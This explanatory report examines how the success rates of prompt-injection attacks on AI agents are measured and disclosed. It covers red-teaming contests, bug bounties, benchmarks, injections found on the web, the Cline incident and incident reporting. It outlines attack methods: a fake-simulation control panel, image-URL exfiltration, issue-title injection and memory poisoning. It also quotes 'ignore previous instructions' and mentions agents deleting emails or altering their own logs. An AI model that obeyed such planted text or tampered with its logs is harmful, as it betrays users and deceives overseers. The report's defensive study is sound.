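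A report also needs records that someone else can check. Shaw's software saves the model, the software versions and the date of each run. For every scenario, it keeps each tool call, anything that blocked it, the agent's final answer and the reason for scoring the attack as a success or a failure. It won't start if it can't plant an attack, if the user's task would never lead the agent to the attack, or if the success condition could never be met. Because such records contain the text of the attacks, developers could give them to an auditor without publishing them. Shaw is withholding the full set of attacks until the final version of the paper is out.

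A standard report would let readers see when two rates aren't comparable, though it wouldn't make every pair comparable. To rank products, developers would also need a common test. One part could use a fixed set of attacks, with an equal number drawn from each product, and another could give the same red-teamers a fixed budget to attack each product. The organisers would have to update the fixed set regularly, keeping some of the old attacks each time.

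Standards bodies have started on parts of this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that CAISI belongs to, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models, and later published a separate list for agents. These lists help companies decide what to test, but don't define how to count successes. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, released an early jailbreak benchmark in October 2025 that compares how safely a model responds with and without an attack. Testers could use the same approach for agents, though they would need to add tools and planted content. Auditors can also certify a company's procedures under ISO/IEC 42001, the International Organization for Standardization's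 standard for managing AI, even if the company has never measured an attack success rate.

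## Outside tests: bug bounties, competitions and independent benchmarks

A developer that tests its own agents chooses the attacker, the scenarios and the results to publish. Outside testing lets other people make some of those choices. Competitions and independent benchmarks measure attack success rates for many companies' models at once, and bug bounties help find flaws that nobody thought to test for. But the people who run these tests often depend on the developers for money or permission.

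### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan held its first large contest for attacking AI agents in March and April 2025 on the Arena, its online red-teaming platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge scored the attacks, and government experts heard appeals.

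Many of the scenarios used direct prompt injection, with the contestant playing the agent's user. In one, the contestant had to get a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records. In another, the contestant had to get a pharmaceutical sales agent to charge $350 for a vial of insulin when the legal limit was $35. Other scenarios let the contestant plant text in material the agent would read.

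The contestants succeeded more than 62,000 times and got every model to break every type of rule they targeted, so the share of scenarios broken at least once couldn't help anyone choose between the models. The overall rate depends on the denominator. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou counted one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. The competition paper reports an average of 12.7%, apparently because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. On that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, though the two kinds were mostly tried in different scenarios.

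The ART benchmark came out of this contest. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one query per scenario, attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, they succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models. Anthropic later dropped the benchmark because its own models did too well on it.

In the second contest, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. It covered only indirect prompt injection and offered $40,000 over three weeks. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools such as email were the easiest to hijack (4.82%), followed by computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded especially often in computer use, at 16.2%.

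To spread the effort evenly, the organisers gave each participant a different set of random names for the models, so nobody could single out the one with the worst reputation. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas. But a small number of skilled people had a large influence on the results, and a contest with different participants might have produced different rates.

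Prizes also affect what people try. In the first contest, Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for contestants who found the most cases of agents refusing when they shouldn't, and $5,000 for newcomers who broke a model for the first time. The ten people with the most breaks could skip ahead in job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. Rewarding the number of breaks encourages people to reuse an attack that works, which raises the attack success rate. The rate would be lower if prizes went to new techniques, because people would try more attacks that fail.

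Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a newer, even larger contest started in October 2026, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that all models on the public Arena now run with guardrails. In the second contest, the organisers had asked companies to switch such filters off. A lower attack success rate in the new contest would therefore not be evidence that the models themselves had improved.

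Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. The best red-teamer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill. If good attackers leave, attack success rates will fall even if agents are no safer.

### Attacks that work on several models

After the second contest, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

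| Attacks collected on | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

The first row is based on only 44 attacks, so its percentages have a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 points. Contestants could also adapt a trick that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Still, the first contest showed much the same pattern, and models from the same developer tended to have the same weaknesses.

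In the most widely successful attack in the second contest, a participant told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. With small changes, the attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The same participant contributed all 63 versions. A buyer who uses one company's agent to check another's gets less protection than their separate attack success rates suggest, since a single text may hijack both.

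Replaying the attacks also changed which model looked worst. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the live contest, but in the replay 45% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The two results measure different things because people in the live contest could keep adjusting an attack to the model they were targeting, while the replay used a fixed set of attacks, most of them collected on the less robust models.

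### Who received the attacks

Gray Swan gave different groups different parts of the data from the second contest.

| Who | What they received |
|---|---|
| The public | The scenarios, the judging software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen |
| Participating developers | The attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute | The full set |
| Other researchers and companies | The option of asking for a test on the full benchmark |

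Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, explains that the 95 attacks were safe to publish because none had worked on a closed model. Withholding the others also stops developers from training on the whole benchmark. But the release carried some risk for people who run agents on Qwen, since they may have no company watching for attacks.

The transfer results show that, under this arrangement, developers may not receive attacks that work on their models. The attacks on Opus 4.5 are among the most dangerous in the set, since they worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. Anthropic and the two institutes received them, but OpenAI would have received one only if somebody had also used it successfully on an OpenAI model or an open one. Google, whose model did worst, isn't among the partners that Dziemian and colleagues name. The institutes could warn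 the other developers, but CAISI says only that it will use its copy to improve its own tests and to advise on future competitions.

Microsoft was more open with an earlier contest and published every attack. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants wrote 208,095 different attacks on a simulated email assistant. Publication was less risky because the assistant existed only for the contest, though some of the attacks might work on real products. Unlike Gray Swan's public release, Microsoft's gave researchers a large number of failed attacks to compare with the successful ones.

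### Who pays for the tests

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on the second contest. Anthropic proposed the contest, and its model ranked first. Meta helped to develop the scenarios. A developer that helps to design a test can steer it, perhaps without meaning to, towards the kinds of attack it has already trained its models to resist. These ties don't show that anyone biased the results, and the random names and automatic checks would have made that harder.

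Gray Swan sells security products to the companies it ranks. Link (2026) announced in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that the company had raised $40 million and had more than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Gray Swan uses attacks from the Arena to train Cygnal, which blocks attacks, and Shade, the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests. It sells more protection if agents look vulnerable, but it also has to keep developers as customers, and they would prefer low attack success rates.

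Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan and a senior author of the second paper, also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee can halt OpenAI's releases, so Kolter has a say in whether OpenAI releases a model that Gray Swan has tested. The field is fairly small, and people who know how to run such a contest often have ties to the companies in it.

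A government could run its own red-teaming competition. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, held its second red-teaming challenge, focused on Asian languages, in 2026. Public funding would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but developers would still have to provide access to unreleased models or models without safeguards.

### What a bug bounty counts

In both of Gray Swan's completed contests, the prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack. A bug bounty can pay thousands of times as much for a single report, because the hunter has to find a way to do damage in a product that people use, with its tools and safeguards in place.

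Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It offered up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for a "rogue action", an attack that changes a victim's account or data. A hidden instruction that made Google Home unlock a door would count, but getting Gemini to write something offensive would not. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistants has also paid up to $30,000. It excludes prompt injections that affect only the person who wrote them.

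OpenAI's original bug bounty, from 2023, excluded most problems with what its models say or do. In March 2026 the company added a safety bounty that covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks one of its agents, as long as the attack works at least half the time. That rule saves staff from investigating attacks that succeeded only by chance, but it leaves out some serious ones. An attack that works 40% of the time doesn't qualify, although an attacker who got it in front of 1,000 agents would hijack about 400 of them.

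In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a range of dangerous questions. It has also run live bounties for prompt injection, including the one it promised for Opus 5.

Companies publish few bug bounty figures for agents alone. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 researchers for 1,469 eligible reports, but those reports covered all its products. Google received 35 reports at a live hacking event for its language model products in 2023 and paid more than $87,000 for them, about $2,500 each. In 2024, it received more than 150 reports about AI and paid over $55,000 for them, less than $400 each. A reader can't tell from these figures whether the average reward fell because Google's products had become safer, the hunters less skilled or the rules stricter.

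A count of valid reports doesn't give an attack success rate, because nobody records the failed attempts. Suppose 2,000 hunters try one agent and send in 40 valid reports, while 50 hunters try another and send in four. The first agent has ten times as many known flaws, but its hunters were only a quarter as likely to find one. If the first company pays ten times as much, its hunters probably worked harder. A company can also lower the count by defining a problem as intended behaviour. After Rehberger took over Claude Code, Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed, so a list of accepted flaws could leave out his attack, which was one of the year's most informative.

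A bounty is more useful as a measurement if the company publishes how much effort participants put in. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a system that protected Claude against jailbreaks. It reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and an estimated 3,700 hours of work, and paid $55,000 to the four people who got through all eight levels. These figures give some idea of how much work a break took, though they aren't an attack success rate. A developer could publish the same figures for prompt injection, along with any large reward that nobody has claimed.

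Bounties are better than fixed tests at finding attack routes that a product's makers missed. At Google's 2023 event, Rehberger and two other researchers hid an instruction in a document shared with the victim. When Bard, as Gemini was then called, read the document, it put the victim's conversation into the address of an image, and loading the image sent the conversation to the attacker. The researchers used Apps Script, another Google service, to get around Google's restriction on where images could come from. A benchmark that checks only whether a model obeys a planted instruction would have missed the image loading and the bypass, both of which Google could fix without changing the model.

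### Thousands of copies of one attack

A large number of successful attacks may exploit only a few weaknesses. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

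The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on the copies. At worst, attacks succeeded against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. This gap could be due to chance, but they saw the same pattern in three of the four setups they tried.

Their explanation is that once a tool finds a trick that works, it keeps rewording it. The tools had checks to force variety, but RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. Human contestants do something similar, as the 63 versions of the simulation attack show. A developer that says it has trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks should therefore also say how many different techniques those attacks used. Bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw,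 which discourages simple repeats.

### Benchmarks from security companies

Some security companies publish their own rankings. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares 22 models from 11 companies, including several that publish little about prompt injection. PromptArmor starts with realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, then adds attacks based on ones its researchers have found in real products. The attacker's aims include stealing data and installing ransomware.

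Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%, and xAI's Grok 4.5 had the highest, at 91.4%. Every rate on the leaderboard matches a whole number of successful attacks out of 210, so Carbon's 2.4% would be five and second-place Gemini 4 Argon's 4.3% would be nine. Chance could easily explain a difference of four, but it is harder to explain the gap between Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, with 21 successful attacks, that way.

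The ranking differs from the one in the developers' own documents. The table compares *FrontierBreach* with attack success rates within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark.

| Model | *FrontierBreach*, with 95% margin | IPI benchmark, and who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 | 8.5% (OpenAI, with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | 2.0% (Anthropic, without safeguards) |
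| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 | 20.0% (Anthropic) and 27.0% (OpenAI) |

Both tests put GPT-5.6 Sol well behind the other two. They rank Astra and Opus 5 differently, but the margins of error on *FrontierBreach* are too wide to say which is safer, and OpenAI and Anthropic used different sets of attacks for the IPI figures. Opus 5's lead over Astra in the system cards probably depends on the choice of attacks, something a buyer couldn't have learned from the developers.

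PromptArmor sells services for assessing the risks of AI vendors, so it benefits when buyers worry about those risks. It also advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other benchmarks. A hard test is useful because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank them, but a security company has as much reason to look for a high attack success rate as a developer has to look for a low one.

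Agents did even worse on another company's benchmark, *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), which tested eight models in 147 workplace scenarios for the AI security company Alice. Every frontier model failed in most of the scenarios, while the average on *FrontierBreach* was 34.9% across its first 21 models. The benchmarks used different models and attacks, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither establishes the normal rate for office agents.

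These rankings also test models, while customers mostly buy finished agents. A company that builds an agent on Grok 4.5 might add safeguards that stop most of the attacks, and one that builds on Gemini 4 Carbon might give its agent so many permissions that a rare successful attack does enormous damage. Outsiders could test finished products too, but those tests are the most likely to require the seller's permission.

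### Legal risk to testers

Someone who attacks a product without permission may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

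A company can also close the tester's account. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a prompt injection test looks much like an attack to an automated monitor. Even people testing their own agents can lose an account. Willison reports that when Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email attacks to his assistant, the flood of messages led Google to suspend the assistant's account.

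Permission to test agents is harder to get because several companies may be involved. An agent might use one company's model in another company's browser and sign in to a third company's website. The model developer can promise not to sue, but it can't make that promise for the other two companies. Embedded assessors avoid most of this legal risk by working under a contract, though the developer then decides what they may examine.

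In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers give researchers a "safe harbour", meaning a promise not to sue them or close their accounts for testing in good faith. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, develops the idea. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and disclosure programmes that cover far more than ordinary security bugs and protect the people who report through them. It also proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company it might affect.

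A centre like that would fill the gap in Gray Swan's data sharing. If someone found an attack on Claude Opus 4.5, the centre could send it to the makers of the other models before anyone published it. The centre would need strict security, since it would hold working attacks on most of the agents in use.

Companies have started to offer testers some protection. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many firms, published a model safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised. Adoption is voluntary, so companies that most want to hide weaknesses are the least likely to adopt it.

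Protection for testers should also have limits. A tester who plants an injection on a public web page could hijack the agents of people outside the test, so testers should use accounts and pages they control. They should also stop once they have shown an attack works. Bounty rules for ordinary software usually require both.

Even if a safe harbour protects testers who attack an agent, they could still be barred from publishing the results. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results. Database companies adopted this practice in the 1980s after an academic's tests embarrassed Oracle. If sellers of agents did the same, a bank could measure an agent's attack success rate but not tell anyone. A law could void such clauses for security tests, which would cost developers far less than a duty to run and publish tests themselves.

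## What incident reports can add to test results

Bug bounties, competitions and benchmarks measure attacks that somebody arranged. To learn how many people have been harmed, researchers need records of attacks on agents in ordinary use. Few such records exist, and most of the publicly known cases come from researchers rather than criminals. But the existing records show ways of attacking agents that tests leave out.

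### From a test rate to harm

A malicious email or web page does damage only if an agent reads it, obeys it and has the permissions the attacker needs. The number of harmful compromises is therefore roughly

attacks sent × share that an agent reads × attack success rate × share of hijacked agents that can do the damage

The number of public reports is lower still, because somebody has to notice the harm and tell others about it.

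The table shows this calculation for two imaginary email agents, one with 10 million users and the other with 20,000. Strangers send each user one malicious email a year.

| | Popular agent | Niche agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Share that the agent reads | 20% | 50% |
| Attack success rate | 0.5% | 20% |
| Share of hijacked agents that can do the damage | 50% | 50% |
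| **Harmful compromises** | **5,000** | **1,000** |
| Share that someone notices and reports | 1% | 10% |
| **Public reports** | **50** | **100** |

The popular agent's attack success rate is 40 times lower than the niche agent's, but its users suffer five times as many compromises because there are far more of them. It also has half as many public reports, so anyone ranking the two by reported incidents would wrongly conclude that the niche agent does more total harm. A regulator should probably look at the popular agent first. Someone choosing an agent should still prefer the popular one, since the yearly risk to each user is 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 20 for the niche agent.

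A developer can also reduce harm without changing the attack success rate. If the popular agent had to ask before forwarding mail, and only 10% of hijacked agents could then cause harm, the number of compromises would fall from 5,000 to 1,000. Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint makes the same point about permissions in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, calling a browser AI that can only summarise "low-risk".

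The formula is a simplification. Attackers may send more attacks to an agent they know is weak, so the factors aren't independent. The success rate in the formula is for the attacks that real attackers send, which may be much cruder than the ones in a test.

### Injections on the public web

The best evidence about those attacks comes from searches of web archives. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) mainly used about half of an October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses. They searched it for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then removed tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

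Site operators planted about four in five of these injections. Only 220 came from users, for example in comments. Adding results from two other search services raised the total to about 15,400, and many of those had little to do with crime. About 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common instruction was to return random numbers.

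Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the injection 3.9% of the time, and the smallest models did so 8% of the time. The overall rate was 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML code, which contains clues that text is hidden. Errors account for part of that difference. One in five HTML runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

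Across all page formats, closed models such as GPT followed 0.6% of the injections. Multiplying that by the share of pages that contained an injection gives about one success for every 20 million pages read. This estimate is very rough. Agents don't visit pages at random, many of the successes would be harmless, and a model that follows an injection when writing a summary might not do so when it has to take an action.

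Google reached a similar view of attackers' skill in April 2026, after searching several versions of the same archive. It mostly found pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections aimed to steal data or delete a user's files, but they were simple, and Google saw little use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

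Neither search covers private email, and the archive leaves out most social media. A site can also show an injection to AI agents but not to the archive's crawler. Searching for known phrases misses disguised text like the examples in *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The searches therefore give a minimum for injections on the public web and provide almost no information about attacks on email agents.

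### Criminals, companies and researchers

Evidence is growing that criminals are trying prompt injection. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes text on live sites meant to commit financial fraud, destroy data or steal the keys that give programs access to online services. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text pushing agents to make cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Planted text is evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show that anyone lost money.

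Ordinary companies use the same technique for marketing. Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicked a button, the prompt instructed their AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. A database of attacks limited to crimes would look very different from one that included these prompts, and it would leave out cases that could do real harm, such as an assistant secretly favouring one company's health advice.

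One of the best-documented cases with real victims involves the coding agent Cline. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that in December 2025 the company set up an automated process in which Claude read problem reports on GitHub and could run commands. Any GitHub user could file a report, and an instruction in the report's title could make Claude run an attacker's code. The attacker could then tamper with temporary files that Cline's nightly release process also used, and through them get the credentials for publishing new versions.

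The researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the flaw on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on February 9, then removed the process within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On February 17 somebody used the exposed credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform, on users' computers. That version stayed up for about eight hours. OpenClaw isn't malicious, so the damage was small, but the same person could have used that access to install malware.

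An attack success rate for Claude would have covered only the first step. Cline was responsible for the shared files, the ignored warning and the botched replacement of credentials. The post-mortem explains how an attacker could have obtained the credential but doesn't establish how this attacker did.

Other cases are less well documented. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case in which an X user reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. Another entry describes a petition to a Brazilian labour court that contained a hidden instruction, reportedly meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu.

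Researchers' demonstrations are far more common than confirmed attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over about ten days in July 2026, four teams showed new ways to attack agents. One team showed that another browser extension could fake a user's click and get Claude for Chrome to read the user's Gmail.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, separated the two kinds of event. They searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged duplicate reports into 487 records. In 336 of these, an agent built on generative AI took the reported action.

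| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempt in use | 56 | 44 |
| The agent failed without any attacker | 38 | 34 |
| A researcher or company disclosed a flaw | 164 | 2 |
| Researchers staged a demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Disclosed flaws and demonstrations make up 72% of these records but only three of the 81 records of actual harm. EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The 44 harmful attacks include methods other than prompt injection, such as malicious add-ons, so fewer than 44 are confirmed prompt injections.

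The registry's contents depend heavily on who publishes. The largest source, with 75 of the 336 records, is embracethered.com, the blog of Johann Rehberger, who broke Claude Code's auto mode. A product could therefore look bad mainly because Rehberger had studied it. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their counts to rank companies or estimate attack success rates. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

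### What the incident databases leave out

Four better-known collections cover AI more broadly. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive run by a nonprofit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of news stories. MITRE, which started the CVE list, lets organisations report AI incidents through a web form and shares anonymised data with a group of contributors. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open catalogue of weaknesses in AI systems.

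| Collection | Where cases come from | What it holds on agent security | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions and editors' own research | 11 of 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 fall under agents and cybersecurity | Incidents nobody made public, and most technical detail |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | No separate total among about 16,358 incidents and hazards | Anything the press ignored |
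| MITRE's scheme | Organisations that choose to report | Anonymised cases that the public can't count | Product comparisons, and companies that stay silent |
| AVID | Voluntary submissions | Weaknesses, so a total wouldn't be a count of attacks | Whether anyone exploited a weakness |

Even the AIID's figure of 11 overstates the number of hijacked agents. Those 11 cases include criminals using AI to attack ordinary computers, and an OpenClaw agent that tried to delete its owner's emails without any attacker being involved. Atherton warns readers not to treat the database's totals as frequencies. The database also has a cluster of cases from Kosovo for the same three months, partly because Atherton had deliberately searched local news there.

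The amount of checking varies as well. In the AI Incident Database, an editor collects published reports of an event and describes who "allegedly" caused it. The record on Cline, *Incident 1680*, links to five reports, two of them by Cline, but has no log of what Claude read and did. Its number shows that the database added it after July, more than five months after the attack. In the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AI writes the summaries and decides whether each event is an incident or only a hazard. One hazard from July 2026 was an agreement to build data centres in Trinidad and Tobago, because they might use a lot of energy. Treating the total of 16,358 as a count of harms would therefore be badly misleading.

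MITRE's scheme could obtain details that never reach the press, but outsiders can't check an anonymous case against other sources. AVID's entries are easier to check, since other researchers can often reproduce a documented weakness. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the AIID, AVID and the OECD monitor are limited to public or volunteered information, while developers and the companies running agents can collect much fuller data on their own systems.

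### What a report on a hijacked agent needs

Incident reports often leave out the details that would explain an attack. Kumar and colleagues couldn't establish the agent's level of access to its tools in any of their 487 records, and for 390 they found no information in their sources on how well any protection had worked. In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues proposed what reports should contain, with input from 23 experts in universities and industry. They argue that a report must cover the agent's whole sequence of steps.

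Suppose a stranger's email in January gets a company's AI assistant to save a false note saying that invoices from a certain address are already approved. In August an employee asks the assistant to pay the outstanding bills, and it pays the attacker. The August conversation looks normal because the attack happened in January. An investigator who saw only the request and the payment might blame the payment software or the employee.

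The table groups the proposed fields and applies them to this case.

| Part of the report | Proposed fields | What an investigator would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and its steps | Messages, reasoning, data read and written, the origin of that data, and how much autonomy the agent had and used | The email left a false note in the assistant's memory, and nobody approved the payment |
| What the agent could do | Tools available and used, actions on the operating system, identity, who delegated the task, login tokens, and which sources the agent trusted | The assistant used the employee's account, and the payment tool worked correctly |
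| Other agents involved | Planned and actual arrangement of agents, their messages to each other, and the protocols they used | A second agent checked the invoice but relied on the same note |

Several fields come in pairs, one for the agent's design and one for what it did, because the two can differ. An assistant might have 30 tools and use two, or have permission to act alone but ask the user anyway. If a report listed only the design, readers couldn't tell whether an injection had led the agent to misuse a safe tool or a faulty tool had caused the damage by itself.

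Companies would have to save most of this before they knew anything was wrong, since some of the text an agent reads disappears when the task ends. EU rules for high-risk systems require companies to keep logs for at least six months. In the invoice case, a company that kept logs only that long would have deleted the record of the January email by August. Keeping everything for years would cost more and conflict with privacy rules that require companies to store as little personal data as possible.

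The list combines expert opinions, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be mandatory. A small company would struggle to fill in all of them. A much shorter report would be enough for comparing products. It would give the product and version, the source of the malicious text, the action the agent took, the permissions it used, and whether safeguards were on.

### Reports can leak secrets

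A complete report on a hijacked email agent would contain the user's email. Several of the proposed fields could be misused, especially the login tokens, which could give a reader access to the same accounts. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish between the evidence a company keeps and the part it discloses, though they consider what to disclose an open research question.

They also describe ways to attack the reporting system itself:

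- An attacker could hijack a company's agent simply to force the company to file a report that reveals confidential information.
- If an authority published only totals, a competitor could file carefully designed reports and combine them with the totals to work out details of a rival's incident.
- An attacker who knows which events a report must cover could design an attack that doesn't show up in it.
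- A hijacked agent could alter its own logs. If companies use agents to write or analyse reports, an attacker could hijack those agents too.

To limit leaks, they suggest that reports use fixed categories instead of free text, each broad enough to cover several incidents. A public report might read "email agent, indirect injection, data sent outside the company" without naming the victim. Engineers learn less from a report with so little detail, and regulators and courts would need fuller versions. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where the law requires some reporting but adds protections like those in NASA's system.

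Publishing an attack success rate carries almost none of these risks, because the rate comes from a test with invented users and contains nobody's email. The danger of leaking data is a reason to restrict detailed incident reports but has little bearing on whether developers should publish rates.

### Does a low test rate predict fewer incidents?

No published study seems to compare an agent's attack success rate with the number of incidents involving the same product, though a developer may have done so internally. Without a published comparison, buyers have to assume that an agent that does well in tests will also do well against attacks in use. That seems likely, since both depend on whether the model follows instructions in text written by strangers, but nobody outside the companies can say how strong the relationship is.

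Public incident counts can't settle the question, because they also depend on how many users a product has and how much attention it gets. A better measure would be a field rate, the share of real injections that succeed when an agent reads them. This rate doesn't depend on how many attacks are sent, so it could be used to compare products with very different numbers of users fairly. To calculate it, a developer would need to know how many injections its agents had read and how many they had followed.

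Checking random sessions would turn up almost no successful attacks if they are anywhere near as rare as one in 20 million pages, so a developer would have to start with the injections its safeguards detect. Suppose that staff confirm 4,000 real injections in a month and find from the logs that agents obeyed 20 of them, a field rate of 0.5%. The developer also plants 1,000 harmless injections in its own test accounts, and the safeguards detect 800. If real injections are as easy to detect as the planted ones, agents read about 5,000 real injections that month and the safeguards missed about 1,000 of them.

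Those missed attacks are the weak point of the method, because text that gets past a detector may also be better at fooling the model. If agents obeyed 10% of the 1,000 missed injections, the field rate would be 2.4% instead of 0.5%. Reviewing a sample of sessions in which agents did something unusual, such as writing to a new address right after reading a stranger's message, would help narrow the range. Reviewers would have to read parts of users' private sessions, so the developer would need strict rules on who could see them.

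The developer could then run the 4,000 known injections against the same version of the agent in a laboratory, with safeguards on and off, alongside its usual test. If 5% of the test attacks and 0.5% of the real injections succeeded under the same settings, the difference would come from the attacks, and would show the developer how much harsher its test was than current conditions. If real injections succeeded more often than test attacks, the developer would need to replace the test.

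One developer's results couldn't show whether test rates predict harm across the market. To find out, a body such as CAISI would need the field rate and the test rate for perhaps a dozen products, all measured the same way. It could collect the logs in confidence and publish both rates for each product.

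## Does compulsory disclosure make products safer?

Governments have forced companies to publish unflattering information for decades. Data breach laws, the disclosure of software flaws and restaurant hygiene grades provide some evidence about what a duty to publish attack success rates might do. Companies seem to change their behaviour when the public can see this information. It is much harder to show that anyone became safer as a result, and nobody has shown it for AI agents.

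### Data breach laws

A data breach notification law makes a company tell people when someone has stolen or exposed their personal data. California's took effect in 2003, and every US state now has one. In 2005, after criminals obtained records on well over 100,000 people from ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, it at first notified only the Californians, because only California required it to, and told the rest after an outcry.

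Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* (2009) gives an economic reason to expect these laws to improve security. Much of the cost of a breach falls on the people whose data the company lost. If the company has to notify all of them and face the publicity, it bears more of that cost and has a reason to spend more on prevention.

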